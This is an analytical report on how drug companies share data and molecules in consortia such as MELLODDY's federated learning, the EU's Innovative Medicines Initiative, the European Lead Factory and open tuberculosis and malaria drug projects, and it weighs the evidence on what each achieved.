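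Its database of patients who received a placebo or standard treatment shows the limits of voluntary sharing. By October 2018, nine companies had contributed data, including Pfizer, Roche and AstraZeneca. Researchers studying the placebo response in rheumatoid arthritis needed trials that lasted at least 24 weeks and recorded pain and two blood measures at set times. *Assessment of Placebo Response in Objective and Subjective Outcome Measures* reports that only five trials in the database qualified, all from 2005 to 2009. The companies had no common rule for which trials to contribute, so each chose its own.

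Project Data Sphere, which an association of chief executives started in 2012, opens cancer trial data to outside researchers. Much of the data companies supplied came from comparison groups, which received a placebo or an existing treatment. *Drug resistant cells with very large proliferative potential grow exponentially*, for instance, used data from the comparison groups of eleven prostate cancer trials, which required only a simple application. The companies withheld data on patients who had taken the new drug, because those results could have helped a competitor.

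Comparison groups are still useful, especially when combined. *A patient-level data meta-analysis of standard-of-care treatments* pooled data on 4,127 patients from these groups in eight prostate cancer trials and compared the standard treatments with each other, which the separate companies had little reason to do. But companies also had to remove or mask some details to protect patients' privacy, which made it harder to study how treatment differs between social groups. *Data Integration Innovations to Enhance Analytic Utility of Clinical Trial Content* set out to address this problem.

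By early 2021 Project Data Sphere held more than 150 datasets from over 100,000 patients. Users had accessed them nearly 20,000 times and published 81 papers, according to *Effective Data Sharing as a Conduit for Advancing Medical Product Development*. That is about one paper for every two datasets, which is a respectable return on data that companies had already paid to collect, though the number of papers is small compared with the number of accesses.

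Companies drew a similar line in animal studies. In eTRANSAFE, a project of Europe's Innovative Medicines Initiative, they shared more than 10,000 drug safety studies, and each company decided for itself what was confidential. *The eTRANSAFE Project on Translational Safety Assessment through Integrative Knowledge Management* lists the most sensitive items as a drug's chemical structure, its target, the disease it was for, and sometimes rare toxic effects that might reveal the target. No company objected to sharing data on control animals, which had not received the drug. The companies now hope to use these records as "virtual control groups", so that new studies need fewer live animals.

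### Training a model without pooling the data

The data that companies refuse to share are often the most useful for predicting how a new molecule will behave. From 2019 to 2022, ten drug companies in the MELLODDY project, also under the Innovative Medicines Initiative, tried to learn from each other's confidential data without seeing them. World Pharma Today's *Major pharma companies including Novartis and Merck build federated learning platform* put the budget at €18.4 million, including €10 million from the drug companies.

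They used federated learning, in which every company starts with the same model and runs it on its own data. Each company calculates how the model's internal numbers, or weights, should change to reduce its errors, and sends only these changes to a central server. The server combines the changes and sends back the result, and the companies update their copies and repeat the process. For example, if Company A calculates that a weight should rise by 0.3 and Company B that it should fall by 0.1, both raise it by the average, 0.1.

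*Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery* (Oldenhof, Ács and colleagues, 2022) describes how MELLODDY's model combined a shared part with a private part for each company. The shared part turned a molecule's structure into features useful for many predictions. Each private part used those features to predict the results of one company's laboratory tests, so a company never had to tell the others what it was testing for.

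| Stayed with each company | Left the company |
|---|---|
| Chemical structures and test results | Encrypted changes to the shared part of the model |
| Names of the tests and the proteins they involved | Anonymised scores of how well the model performed |
| The private part of the model | |

Companies that keep their data in-house can still leak information about them. Oldenhof and colleagues report that an attacker who saw one company's changes to the model could tell with more than 90 percent accuracy whether that company had trained on a particular compound. This could reveal what a rival was working on.

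The companies therefore hid their changes with secret numbers that cancel out when added. Suppose companies A and B privately agree on the number 5.2. A adds it to its change of 0.3 and sends 5.5, while B subtracts it from its change of −0.1 and sends −5.3. The server can't work out either company's change, but the two numbers it receives still add up to 0.2, which gives the correct average of 0.1. MELLODDY added another secret number that only the companies could remove, so the server could not see the total either.

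With two companies this would be pointless, because each could subtract its own change from the total and see the other's. With ten, a company might still discover that another had used a certain compound, but not which one. If one company left, the others could compare the totals before and after to infer its contribution. Oldenhof and colleagues suggest a contract that lets companies join or leave only in groups. Adding random noise to the changes would have given a mathematical guarantee of privacy, but it made the predictions too inaccurate.

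The platform was meant to reduce the need for trust, but companies still needed extensive checks to trust it. An outside firm audited the platform, each company's security experts reviewed it, and at least three companies had to check every later change to the code.

### How much the ten companies gained

The companies trained on more than 2.6 billion measurements of over 21 million molecules, according to the project's results paper, *MELLODDY* (2022). All ten got better models than they could train alone, but the gains were small. The joint models were typically 4 percent better at classifying molecules as active or inactive and 2 percent better at estimating how strong an effect would be.

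These percentages measure how much of the gap to a perfect score the joint model closed. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* gives the companies' own models a starting score of 0.6 to 0.8 for classification, where 1 is perfect. A model that began at 0.70 would have 0.30 left to gain, so a 4 percent improvement would take it to about 0.71. For estimates of strength, a score of 0.35 would rise to about 0.36. The range of molecules for which the models could make confident predictions grew by more, about 10 percent according to Oldenhof and colleagues, or 12 percent according to the later review.

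The gains were noticeably larger for predicting side effects and how the body absorbs and removes a drug, which every company has to test whatever disease it works on. In other areas, the companies' tests overlapped little, and large companies had plenty of their own data. Adding more data kept improving the predictions, but by a smaller amount each time.

Companies with the most data had the least to gain. *Pharma Learns to Share as Their AI Demands More Data* (Amsen, 2026) quotes Andrew Buchanan, a former AstraZeneca scientist: "If you put a lot of data in, you didn't get much out." Membership fees could not prevent free-riding, because a company could pay its fee and still contribute little data. The obvious remedy would be to reward companies according to how much their data improved the model, but MELLODDY's privacy protection made this difficult because it hid each company's contribution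 from the others.

### Federated protein models in 2025 and 2026

Later projects addressed a narrower problem with less public data. The AI Structural Biology Network, which the Berlin company Apheris runs for nine drug companies, works on models that predict how a molecule fits into a protein. The public Protein Data Bank holds more than 240,000 structures, but only about 10,600 contain an approved or experimental drug, according to Apheris' *AI Structural Biology (AISB) Network*. Companies hold many more privately.

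AbbVie and Johnson & Johnson began the first project, and Astex, Bristol Myers Squibb and Takeda joined in October 2025. The five further trained OpenFold3, an openly available model, on 20,167 private structures. Tests on 1,056 structures held back from training gave these results, which come from Apheris' *AlphaFold is running out of data*:

| Share of predictions that were accurate | Before joint training | After joint training |
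|---|---|---|
| Contact area between protein and molecule | 35.6% | 52.1% |
| Position of the molecule | 28.9% | 46.8% |

This gain looks much larger than MELLODDY's, but the two have different baselines. MELLODDY compared its joint model with what each company could do alone, while the baseline here is a public model that was not trained on the companies' data. Training on one company's structures would have produced some of the improvement. Apheris says the joint model also beat every model trained on a single company's structures, which matters more to a company deciding whether to join. Apheris sells the software, so it has an interest in a good result, but the companies can check the model against their own unpublished structures.

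Each company supplied 16 powerful processors for about a month and sent an update of roughly 2 gigabytes every few minutes. No round could finish until the slowest company had replied. Apheris' *A new operational standard for industrial federation* calculates that a 24-second delay in each round would add 40 minutes over 100 rounds. The companies also had to agree beforehand on how to prepare their data and which structures were good enough to include, without seeing each other's data.

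Accounts differ on who benefits. Amsen wrote in April 2026 that the companies' training would improve the public tool for everyone. But under the terms Apheris describes, the participating companies own the finished model's weights. Those terms reserve the improved version for members, although it is built on public science, including OpenFold3 and training data that was mostly free.

Other federated projects have tried to deal with unequal contributions by choosing their partners. Eli Lilly lets smaller companies use its prediction models through its TuneLab platform, and in return trains the models on their data. By April 2026 it had accepted only about 50 of more than 600 applicants, after interviews about the quality of their science. Because Lilly owns the platform, this is closer to a trade with each partner than to a consortium. In FAITE, a pilot project on antibodies and similar drugs,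 five companies used the law firm Faegre Drinker as their honest broker. The firm's *FAITE Assisted in Leveraging Federated Learning to Develop Predictive Models* (2026) says that Faegre Drinker collected information from the companies and gave them anonymised analyses to help design the training.

Federated learning can't supply data that no company has. Companies mostly study molecules that seem promising for known diseases, so they have little data on others. Ola Engkvist, an AstraZeneca chemist who worked on MELLODDY, told Amsen that it may be better to produce new data together and publish them than to build more complicated federated systems. OpenBind, a project at Britain's Diamond Light Source, aims eventually to produce and publish half a million structures of proteins with molecules attached. AstraZeneca is trying both approaches. It belongs to the open LIGAND-AI project and has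 joined AbbVie, Bristol Myers Squibb and Johnson & Johnson in the network's next private model, which will predict how tightly a molecule binds.

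## The Innovative Medicines Initiative and its successor, 2008–2026

MELLODDY and eTRANSAFE were projects of the Innovative Medicines Initiative (IMI), which began in 2008 as a partnership between the European Union and EFPIA, the trade association of Europe's large drug companies. The EU paid universities, small firms, patient groups and regulators to take part in IMI projects. Large drug companies got no EU money and instead matched the EU's contribution, mostly in kind.

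*The Innovative Medicines Initiative* (Laverty and Meulien, 2019), a review by two of the initiative's senior managers, gives IMI's budget as €2 billion for the first phase and up to €3.276 billion for the second, IMI2. IMI2 projects cost about €3.01 billion, of which the EU paid €1.46 billion, according to the European Commission's *Interim Evaluation of the Horizon Europe Framework Programme for Research and Innovation* (2025). The Innovative Health Initiative (IHI) replaced IMI in 2021. It had a budget of €2.4 billion and added makers of medical devices, imaging equipment and biotechnology as partners. BioWorld reported that IHI planned to back 30 large projects by 2030.

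### How companies and universities form a project

Companies initiated most IMI2 projects. Suppose six of them need a better blood test for liver damage. They agree on what the project should achieve and promise staff and samples worth €10 million. IMI adds €10 million of EU money for the public partners and publishes the topic. Universities, small firms and patient groups then form teams and send in short proposals, which independent experts rank. The winning team and the six companies then write a full plan together for a second review.

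The companies therefore chose the research question, but outside experts chose their partners. Applicants submitted 579 eligible proposals for 123 projects. Established professors had an advantage because they already knew people in other fields and countries. IMI's staff could not help newcomers find partners, since that would have been unfair to the other teams.

IMI2 also held some single-stage calls, in which companies and public partners applied together from the start. IHI wants more of these, but its participants have to cover at least 45 percent of project costs themselves. The European Commission's *Interim evaluation of the Innovative Health Initiative (IHI)* (2024), which the consultancy Prognos carried out, warns that during the three-month application period, teams may struggle to find partners willing to contribute that much.

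### What an in-kind contribution is worth

About 88 percent of the private contribution to IMI2 was in kind, so the claim that industry matched the EU's money depends on how companies value their own staff and materials. A company records the hours its employees spend on a project and converts them into euros. An auditor chosen by the company then certifies the total.

IMI's staff could ask to see companies' timesheets, but many companies refused because the sheets might reveal what else their scientists were working on. *More private than public*, a critical 2020 report by the lobbying watchdog Corporate Europe Observatory, takes this from an official 2017 evaluation. The evaluators doubted that the timesheets would reveal much. Companies could also count the hours they spent in the groups that wrote IMI's research topics.

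Even accurate timesheets would show only what a contribution cost the company, not whether the company had done anything extra. EFPIA once said that IMI projects "replicate work that individual companies would have had to do anyway", and presented this as a saving for its members. A company that moves ten chemists from its own project to a joint one doesn't increase its research spending.

The European Commission cites a "leverage factor" of 1.06, meaning that private partners put in €1.06 for every euro from the EU. This mostly reflects a requirement that they match the EU's contribution. The figure is not evidence against Irwin and Klenow's objection to the SEMATECH subsidy, which was that companies can pay for joint research themselves if it saves them money.

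### A negotiated middle way on ownership

The Structural Genomics Consortium bans patents on its results, and imec generally owns what its shared programmes produce. IMI did neither. It set some basic rules and left the partners in each project to negotiate the rest:

| Subject | Basic rule | What the partners decide |
|---|---|---|
| Background | Each partner keeps what it owned before and lists what it is bringing | Which knowledge, data and materials to bring |
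| Ownership of results | Results belong to the partner that produced them | The owner decides whether and how to protect them |
| Use within the project | All partners get access on equal terms | Detailed terms for sharing data |
| Commercial use | Partners can negotiate access once a result is mature enough | Price and other conditions, case by case |
| Publication | IMI favours open access | Exceptions to protect partners' legitimate interests |

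For example, a university might bring a line of liver cells to a project, and a company's scientist might use them to develop a new safety test. The university still owns the cells, and the company owns the test. Both can use the test in the project. Laverty and Meulien say this access also lets partners validate or develop results further. If the university wants to sell the test to hospitals, it has to make a deal with the company.

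All partners sign the same kind of grant agreement with IHI, as they did with IMI, but they negotiate a separate consortium agreement among themselves. Vaudano (2025) argues in *The Innovative Health Initiative public–private partnership* that this builds trust, because everyone knows beforehand what they will have to share. The separate agreement also lets a project building a public database choose different terms from one developing an antibiotic.

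In 2010 the League of European Research Universities complained that the rules made partners "basically give away all their IP for free", and that EFPIA's lawyers would hardly negotiate. The rules also caused problems for small firms that sell research tools such as biomarkers. Their investors expect them to sell exclusive rights or the whole firm, but a large company has less reason to buy either if it already has access to the results.

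IMI2 brought the rules closer to those of the EU's other research programmes, with fewer exceptions. The 2017 evaluation still recommended letting partners negotiate exclusive rights, but IMI's board decided this would have to wait for a future programme.

Corporate Europe Observatory says that small firms then left. Their share of EU-funded participations fell from 16 percent in the first phase to under 12 percent in the first years of IMI2. The Commission's 2024 evaluation puts their share at 16.1 percent by the end of 2022, still below IMI2's target of 20 percent. The early fall doesn't seem to have lasted, though the two evaluations may have counted slightly differently.

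Negotiation also favours the partners with the most lawyers. In 2013 the Mario Negri Institute, an Italian non-profit, withdrew from COMBACTE, an IMI project on clinical trials of antibiotics. Under a draft agreement from GSK, the institute would have needed the company's permission to see the full data from a trial it was helping to run, and GSK could have blocked it from publishing an analysis. GSK argued that it needed secrecy while regulators considered the drug. The institute offered to wait two years before publishing, but GSK refused. An official involved in IMI told the institute that the partners had to settle their own terms.

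Laverty and Meulien write that early fears about publication and ownership "have proven to be unfounded", and cite nearly 5,000 publications by the end of 2018. That number shows that companies did not generally stop scientists from publishing, but not how many partners accepted terms like GSK's or stayed away because of them.

### The European Lead Factory

The flexible rules also allowed one of IMI's most ambitious experiments in sharing. Large drug companies own collections of hundreds of thousands of small molecules, which they normally keep private. To look for a drug that acts on a particular protein, they use robots to test the whole collection against that protein. Chemists then start from the few molecules that have an effect, called hits.

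In the European Lead Factory, which began in 2013, seven companies pooled about 300,000 of their molecules. The project also planned to synthesize up to 200,000 new ones from ideas that chemists around Europe submitted. A company that supplied the average share of about 43,000 molecules could eventually test its own proteins against more than 500,000.

Universities and small firms could use the collection without supplying any molecules. According to *Using Microscale Thermophoresis to Characterize Hits from High-Throughput Screening*, they could propose a protein, and if reviewers approved it, a screening centre with sites in Scotland and the Netherlands tested it against every molecule. The submitter then received a final list of at most 50 hits, with the right to use them as research tools or develop drugs from them.

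The companies protected everything else through an honest broker, a data platform that controlled access to the screening results. Suppose a university's protein produces 400 possible hits, many of them from one company's collection. The university gets a list of 50 and can build a drug project on any of them, including that company's molecules, but it can't look through the other 350 later. Nobody could change a list after it was issued.

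A company therefore gave up control of a few molecules at a time, and only after they had proved useful for someone else's protein. A royalty scheme linked to the progress of the resulting drug projects helped protect the value of the molecules the companies had supplied. This was a fairly good bargain for a company, because a molecule that is never tested against the right protein earns nothing.

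*The European Lead Factory* (Karawajczyk, Orrling and colleagues, 2017) reports that the Lead Factory had completed 83 screening campaigns and found more than 4,500 hits by early 2017. A later review of the same title (2024) counts about 270 proteins and other targets over the whole project. Margit Mahlapuu of the University of Gothenburg founded a company to develop molecules for type 2 diabetes from one list of hits, and the drug company Servier signed a deal to develop them further. The charity Parkinson's UK set up a company based on hits that a Sheffield scientist had obtained after failing to find good ones in public and commercial collections.

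The project ended on 30 November 2023, according to the European Lead Factory's *About us* page. According to CORDIS, the EU's research database, the organisers had planned to create a foundation and keep the collection running for three more years, but too few partners supported the plan and the organisers found no other funding. Two drug companies shared their molecules for another six months so that unfinished work could be completed.

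The sharing rules had worked for a decade, so they probably weren't the main problem. A physical collection needs annual funding for robots, storage and staff. The companies may also have had less to gain by then, since they had already tested many of their most interesting proteins.

### What happens to other results when the money stops

The work of some projects continued in permanent organizations. EHDEN, which put European patient records into a common format so that researchers could study them without collecting the data in one place, became a foundation, as did a network of hospitals that test medicines for children.

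CHEM21 was less successful. Durham University developed a cheaper way to make flucytosine, a medicine for a fungal infection that kills many people with HIV, and by early 2017 the drug company Sanofi had a design for a larger version of the process. Three years later, Corporate Europe Observatory found no sign that anyone was using the process to make the medicine. Durham had patented some of the work but had not licensed it, and Sanofi did not answer the group's questions. IMI had not required either partner to bring a cheaper product to patients.

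IHI has since tightened its rules for clinical studies. Partners must make their best efforts to keep any resulting products available on fair terms, and must report on those efforts for four years after a project ends. IHI also lets companies count some of the cost of maintaining and spreading results towards their in-kind contribution. This could help with a database that needs modest upkeep, but a future project like the Lead Factory would still need funding after those four years.

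### What the official evaluations found

Prognos examined IMI2's documents and project data, prepared case studies and interviewed 20 people for the Commission's 2024 evaluation. All 20 worked for the programme, represented its partners or member countries, or had received its money. The main results against IMI2's own targets were:

| Measure | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Project "assets" that reached a significant milestone | 50 | 439 |
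| New tools and processes in use at participating companies | 50 | 524 |
| New ways of classifying diseases or patients | 30 | 46 |
| Publications | 1,500 | 2,167 |
| Projects with results available to outsiders | 50% | 58.3% |
| Projects involving patient or health professionals' groups | 80% | 63.1% |
| Contributions from outside the drug industry | €300 million | €270 million |

IMI2 also completed 24 regulatory procedures, twice its target. These included formal opinions from the European Medicines Agency on new research methods. Such opinions are harder to obtain than a publication.

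The figure of 439 assets is much less informative. Laverty and Meulien explain that an asset could be a method or a set of training materials, and that publishing a paper could count as a significant milestone. Results also counted as available to outsiders even if people had to pay for them. The programme beat its target almost ninefold, so the target was probably too easy.

Prognos did not attempt a cost-effectiveness analysis, because many benefits had yet to appear and it could find no similar programme for comparison. It judged administrative costs reasonable, at 4.5 percent of the EU's contribution. But nobody has estimated what European scientists and companies would have achieved if the EU had spent the money on ordinary grants.

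An earlier evaluation, in 2017, was harsher. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, it found no example of IMI bringing a new or safer treatment to patients, and criticised IMI for operating for almost ten years without proper indicators of its impact. Because medicines take so long to develop, the lack of new treatments was less damning than the failure to measure progress properly.

The European Commission's 2025 evaluation names two products. One is an approved vaccine against the Zaire type of Ebola virus. After the outbreak that began in West Africa in 2014, IMI2 spent over €300 million on Ebola research, including vaccine trials, manufacturing and diagnostic tests. The other is Emblaveo, a drug combination for serious infections that resist other antibiotics, which the EU approved in April 2024. The IMI project COMBACTE-CARE had supported two of its clinical studies since 2015.

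In both cases IMI helped to test a product rather than invent it. Still, Emblaveo is a good example of a drug that may have needed public money. Doctors try to use new antibiotics as little as possible so that bacteria don't become resistant to them, so companies sell little of them. Rivals can cooperate even on clinical trials because none of them expects to make much money from the drug.

The Ebola work is a weaker argument for letting companies set the agenda. Corporate Europe Observatory points out that IMI's original plans did not include the disease, although a Canadian government laboratory had a promising vaccine in 2003. IMI could respond to an emergency fairly quickly, but it had done nothing to prepare for Ebola, and an IMI project on that vaccine began in March 2015, after the worst of the outbreak had passed.

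### Did industry set the agenda?

EFPIA prepared IMI's research strategy. Companies also dominated the groups that developed the topics for each call, sometimes by 20 representatives to one. IMI had a scientific committee, but one member told Corporate Europe Observatory that a useful proposal would not go ahead unless a company agreed to match the funding. The 2017 evaluation called the process "too much top-down industry driven".

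The group compared IMI's projects with a World Health Organization list of medical research priorities. It found 17 projects on Alzheimer's disease, 12 on diabetes and 10 on cancer, all subjects in which companies were already investing heavily. Seven of the priorities had no projects, and malaria and HIV had at most one loosely related project each.

IMI's office replied that its job was to improve the health of Europeans, and that other EU programmes covered diseases of poverty. The European Commission's 2024 evaluation reports that IMI2 addressed 11 of 12 WHO priority areas. That measure covers the priorities that IMI2's own strategy had adopted, so a programme can score well on it without addressing malaria.

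Corporate Europe Observatory's count also has a weakness: it weights every project equally, whatever its budget. By the end of 2018, IMI's two phases had put €1.1 billion into infectious diseases, including resistant bacteria and vaccines, compared with just over €300 million for brain disorders. Companies steered IMI away from diseases of the poor, but they did not spend the money only on their most profitable products.

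The group also worried about projects that brought companies and regulators together. One of them, ADAPT-SMART, studied how to approve some medicines earlier with less initial evidence. Its members included twenty large drug companies but only two research institutes and two patient groups. Regulators have to help develop new tests before they will trust them, as they did with the kidney markers. But deciding how much evidence a company must provide is much closer to setting the rules for its products, and the companies have an obvious interest in the outcome.

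EFPIA called the report a "biased, misrepresentation" and listed IMI's results, including 136 validated biomarkers and 35 validated drug targets. The list is a fair reply to the claim that IMI produced nothing, but it doesn't address who chose the research topics. Laverty and Meulien give a better defence, arguing that companies know where their drug projects have failed and which problems they are willing to work on together, and that there would be no partnership without their commitment.

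That is a good reason to let companies choose how to spend their own half of the budget. It is less convincing for the public half, since the EU could fund some topics that no company wants to match.

### The successor and the budget from 2028

IHI has opened up the process somewhat. Anyone can suggest a topic through its website, and a larger advisory panel includes patients and health professionals. But the Commission and industry still have equal votes on the board, and projects still need partners who can contribute substantially.

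Companies based outside the EU have also found it harder to take part. IHI lowered the limit from 30 to 20 percent for contributions from outside the EU and its associated countries, and new contract rules created problems for firms in Switzerland, where several large drug companies have their headquarters. IHI's staff found a workaround. If the EU wants rivals to share their best data, excluding some of the companies that hold it is counterproductive.

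IHI's legal basis ties it to the EU budget for 2021 to 2027. It must launch its last calls for proposals by the end of 2027, or in exceptional cases by the end of 2028, and its projects should finish by the end of 2031. Another partnership would need new legislation, funding in the EU budget that begins in 2028, and new commitments from the companies.

The evidence for that decision will mostly come from IMI2. IHI's first projects began only in spring 2023, and the Commission said in 2025 that it was too early to judge their results. Some of IMI2's results are still emerging, but the EU can already check which IMI2 databases, networks and tests people still use now that their grants have ended.

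## Open drug discovery for tuberculosis and neglected diseases

Drug companies earn little from medicines for tuberculosis (TB), a bacterial infection that usually attacks the lungs, so secrecy protects little revenue, as with new antibiotics for resistant infections. The same is true of medicines for tropical diseases such as malaria and sleeping sickness, because most of the patients are poor. About 10 million people fell ill with TB in 2019 and 1.4 million died of it (Aldridge and Barros-Aguirre, *The Tuberculosis Drug Accelerator at year 10*, 2021). But only three of the 1,556 new medicines that reached the market worldwide between 1975 and 2004 were for TB (Casenghi, Cole and Nathan, *New Approaches to Filling the Gap in Tuberculosis Drug Discovery*, 2007).

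The standard treatment for ordinary TB costs about $30 per patient, according to Duncan's *The TB Drug Accelerator* (2024), a presentation from the Gates Foundation. If all 10 million patients took a new treatment at that price, its makers would share $300 million a year, which would have to cover the pills and years of trials. Companies can charge more for drugs against resistant TB, but only about 2 percent of the people who fell ill in 2019 had multidrug-resistant TB.

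Companies also need each other's drugs. TB patients take several at once, because bacteria that develop resistance to one will probably still die from another. A company that invents one excellent TB drug therefore has only part of a treatment. For both reasons, rivals can share much more of the work of developing a TB drug than they would for a cancer drug, including the molecules and even the clinical trials.

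### The TB Drug Accelerator

The Gates Foundation launched the TB Drug Accelerator in 2010. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Pharma cos join research institutions to speed up discovery* names Abbott, AstraZeneca, Bayer, Eli Lilly, GSK, Merck and Sanofi as the partner companies. The companies agreed to open parts of their compound collections to each other and to four research institutions, and to develop the best prospects together, whichever company they came from. The Accelerator had more than 20 partners by April 2026, according to Liverpool School of Tropical Medicine's *LSTM joins global consortium accelerating the development of new tuberculosis treatments* (2026).

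Members sign an agreement on cooperation and data sharing. They share their results and chemical structures with each other, and commit to making any resulting drugs available worldwide. They meet twice a year, and a management team decides which projects to continue, with advice from outside scientists. Sharing is limited to members, but a charity organises the group and pays for much of the work.

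Drug companies made thousands of beta-lactams, the group of compounds that includes penicillin, in the decades after the Second World War. They rarely tested them on TB because scientists assumed that the bacterium would resist them. *Identification of β-Lactams Active against Mycobacterium tuberculosis* (Gold, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how four rivals, GSK, Sanofi, Lilly and MSD (the name Merck uses outside North America), sent about 8,900 of these compounds to academic and government laboratories.

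At first the laboratories received only numbered samples. An independent firm kept the results in an online vault, with a separate folder for each company. Before revealing a structure, a company checked whether it needed the compound for another project or had promised it to someone else, and then gave permission in writing. The companies revealed more as the number of compounds fell:

| Stage | Compounds | Who knew the structures |
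|---|---|---|
| First screening | About 8,900 | Only the company that owned each compound |
| Measuring how strong each one was | 1,968 | All partners, for 638 of them |
| Detailed study | 48 | All partners |
| Measuring drug levels in mice | 7 | All partners |

About 18 percent of the compounds almost completely stopped the bacteria from growing, most of them when combined with a second drug that blocks the bacterium's defences. A normal TB screen of a company's collection rarely finds this effect in more than 1 percent of compounds. The four collections also overlapped surprisingly little, so pooling them gave the scientists many more kinds of molecule to choose from.

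The best compound left infected mice with 87 percent fewer bacteria in their lungs than untreated mice had. But when the scientists gave the seven finalists to healthy mice by mouth, less than 2 percent of each dose reached the blood. That is a serious problem because tuberculosis patients take pills for months, and chemists have been trying for decades to improve the absorption of beta-lactams.

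The partners chose compounds by consensus and reported no significant conflicts. When a compound barely met the criteria, its owner decided whether to continue. Gold and colleagues thought a smaller team should take over for later development, since so many decision-makers could slow the work.

By March 2024 the Accelerator had produced 12 candidates for human trials. Seven were still active, and none of those had moved beyond Phase 2, the medium-sized trials that give a first idea of whether a drug works. Another 21 projects were at earlier stages. This is a respectable output for a neglected disease, although the figures come from the programme's funder.

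Sharing within the Accelerator has not ended private ownership. MSD gave the Gates Medical Research Institute, the Gates Foundation's non-profit drug developer, an exclusive worldwide licence to study two of its TB compounds, according to the Access to Medicine Foundation's *MSD shares high-value intellectual property assets to accelerate drug development for tuberculosis*. McKenna (2025) reports in the *2025 Tuberculosis Treatment Pipeline Report* that one MSD compound was in Phase 1 by 2025.

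Some companies have gone further and tested their drugs together in patients. Johnson & Johnson's *First of its kind global collaboration launched to develop transformative treatment regimens* describes PAN-TB, a partnership that also includes GSK, Otsuka, Evotec and the Gates organisations. Its first trial combined Johnson & Johnson's bedaquiline with drugs from Otsuka and others, in the hope of curing TB in three months or less instead of six.

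PAN-TB planned to enrol 514 people but stopped after 93. After two months, the two new combinations had cleared the bacteria from the sputum of 28 and 31 percent of the patients with results, compared with 35 percent on standard treatment. The partners presented these results at a conference in November 2024, so other groups could take them into account when choosing their own combinations.

### Collections that anyone can test

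In 2010 GSK published the structures of 13,533 compounds that stopped malaria parasites from growing in the laboratory, which it had found by testing about two million molecules. Novartis and St. Jude Children's Research Hospital in the United States ran similar screens. *Antileishmanial Activity of Compounds Derived from the Medicines for Malaria Venture* reports that the three together tested 4 million compounds and found 20,000 hits.

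A published structure is of limited use to a biologist who can't make the molecule. The Medicines for Malaria Venture, a non-profit in Geneva, therefore chose 400 varied compounds from the screens and offered physical samples to researchers. Half of the compounds in this "Malaria Box" looked suitable for developing into pills, and the other half were mainly useful as research tools (Spangenberg, Burrows and colleagues, *The Open Access Malaria Box*, 2013). Researchers who received the box had to make their results public.

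Almost 200 research groups received the Malaria Box, a collection of compounds from Medicines for Malaria Venture. *Open Source Drug Discovery with the Malaria Box Compound Collection* (Van Voorhis, Adams and colleagues, 2016) reports the results of 236 new sets of tests. It suggests how 135 of the compounds kill the malaria parasite and shows that many compounds also worked against other parasites and bacteria. Medicines for Malaria Venture later put together a "Pathogen Box" with compounds for several diseases, and Duffy, Sykes and colleagues (2017) tested these compounds against parasites they were not already known to kill.

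Giving away free compound samples was a cheap way to get hundreds of biologists to work on neglected diseases. The companies also gave up fairly little, since they shared a small part of their collections and kept the rest private. But a hit is a very early result. It takes years of further work to turn one into a molecule that is safe, lasts long enough in the body and costs little to make, and the sample programs did not fund that work.

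### Projects without secrets

Open Source Malaria tries to do this later chemistry in public. Its founder, Matthew Todd, a chemist at University College London, set out the project's rules in *Six Laws of Open Source Drug Discovery* (2019). All data are open, anyone may take part, and nobody may patent the results. Participants are also expected to offer suggestions rather than just criticism, to hold discussions in public rather than by email, and to accept that no laboratory owns the project.

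The ban on patents goes further than the Structural Genomics Consortium's, because the project's goal is the medicine itself and not just the tools for finding it. Scientists post their experiments online as they do them, including the failures, so a chemist in another country can point out a mistake the same week instead of reading about it in a journal two years later.

The project took its first family of molecules from GSK's open 2010 release. But progress has been slow. The project was still working on several families of potential drugs in late 2025, according to *Addressing infectious diseases in Africa by accelerating drug discovery through data science*, and it has not taken a drug into human trials.

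The COVID Moonshot was much larger and faster. In March 2020, scientists at Britain's Diamond Light Source published images of small chemical fragments attached to the coronavirus's main protease, an enzyme the virus needs to copy itself. They and their partners then invited chemists anywhere to design molecules that would block the enzyme. *Open Science Discovery of Potent Non-Covalent SARS-CoV-2 Main Protease Inhibitors* reports more than 18,000 designs, 2,400 synthesized molecules and 10,000 laboratory measurements, all published without patents.

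The organisers made only about one molecule for every seven or eight designs, so they used machine learning and simulations of how molecules bind to help choose which ones to make. They developed a promising new type of inhibitor, but none of their compounds had entered human trials by the time the main results appeared in 2023.

Some of the Moonshot's scientists continued in ASAP Discovery, an open project to find drugs against viruses that might cause future pandemics. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded the project through a programme that it ended in 2025.

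### Partnerships that use patents

The TB Alliance and the Drugs for Neglected Diseases initiative (DNDi) are non-profits that develop medicines with help from companies and universities. They often hold patents or licences, and use them to control who makes a drug and on what terms. Unlike the fully open projects, they have brought new medicines to patients.

The TB Alliance acquired the rights to the drug pretomanid from a company in 2002. In its Nix-TB trial in South Africa, 109 people took pretomanid with bedaquiline and linezolid for about six months. Their TB resisted most drugs or had not responded to other treatment, or they could not tolerate that treatment. Six months after finishing, 98 (90 percent) had recovered and remained free of TB. The trial had no comparison group, but doctors had previously cured a far smaller share of such patients, with treatments that could last two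 years. But about four in five patients in the trial had nerve damage, mostly from the linezolid.

American regulators approved pretomanid for this combination in 2019. The TB Alliance gave Mylan, a maker of generic drugs, an exclusive licence in rich countries. In poor and middle-income countries, other manufacturers could also obtain licences. A project without patents could not have offered Mylan exclusive rights in return for making a drug with such a small market.

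DNDi did something similar with fexinidazole, which a drug company had abandoned decades earlier. The existing treatment for advanced sleeping sickness required hospital infusions, which are difficult to provide in remote parts of central Africa. In a trial of 394 patients, treatment succeeded in 91 percent of those who took fexinidazole pills and 98 percent of those who had the infusions, but the pills could reach people who lived far from a hospital. Sanofi makes the drug and donates it.

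Both partnerships started with a known drug compound, while Open Source Malaria started with hits from a screen. The partnerships also had much more money. Bruning-Barry, Ambroso and colleagues' *Toxicity and toxicokinetic assessment of an anti-tubercular drug pretomanid in cynomolgus monkeys* lists the Gates Foundation and public bodies in six countries as supporters of a single animal study. Given these differences, it would be unfair to conclude that medicines come from patents rather than openness.

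Public or charitable ownership does not guarantee access either. Årdal and Røttingen (2015) found in *An Open Source Business Model for Malaria* that governments and charities pay for most research on malaria drugs and vaccines but restrict access to the results through patents. Investors had paid for little of the work, so nobody needed those patents to earn a return. Such patents are useful if the owner uses them to bargain for low prices and reliable supply, as the TB Alliance tried to do.

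### Does openness speed up discovery?

Supporters often say that open collaboration speeds up drug discovery. Tanya Parish, who works on TB drugs in Liverpool, said that Accelerator partners had advanced candidates "further and faster than would be possible in isolation". *Addressing infectious diseases in Africa* cites the Moonshot as proof that crowdsourcing can find drugs more quickly and cheaply. Neither compares these projects with similar ones that kept their results secret.

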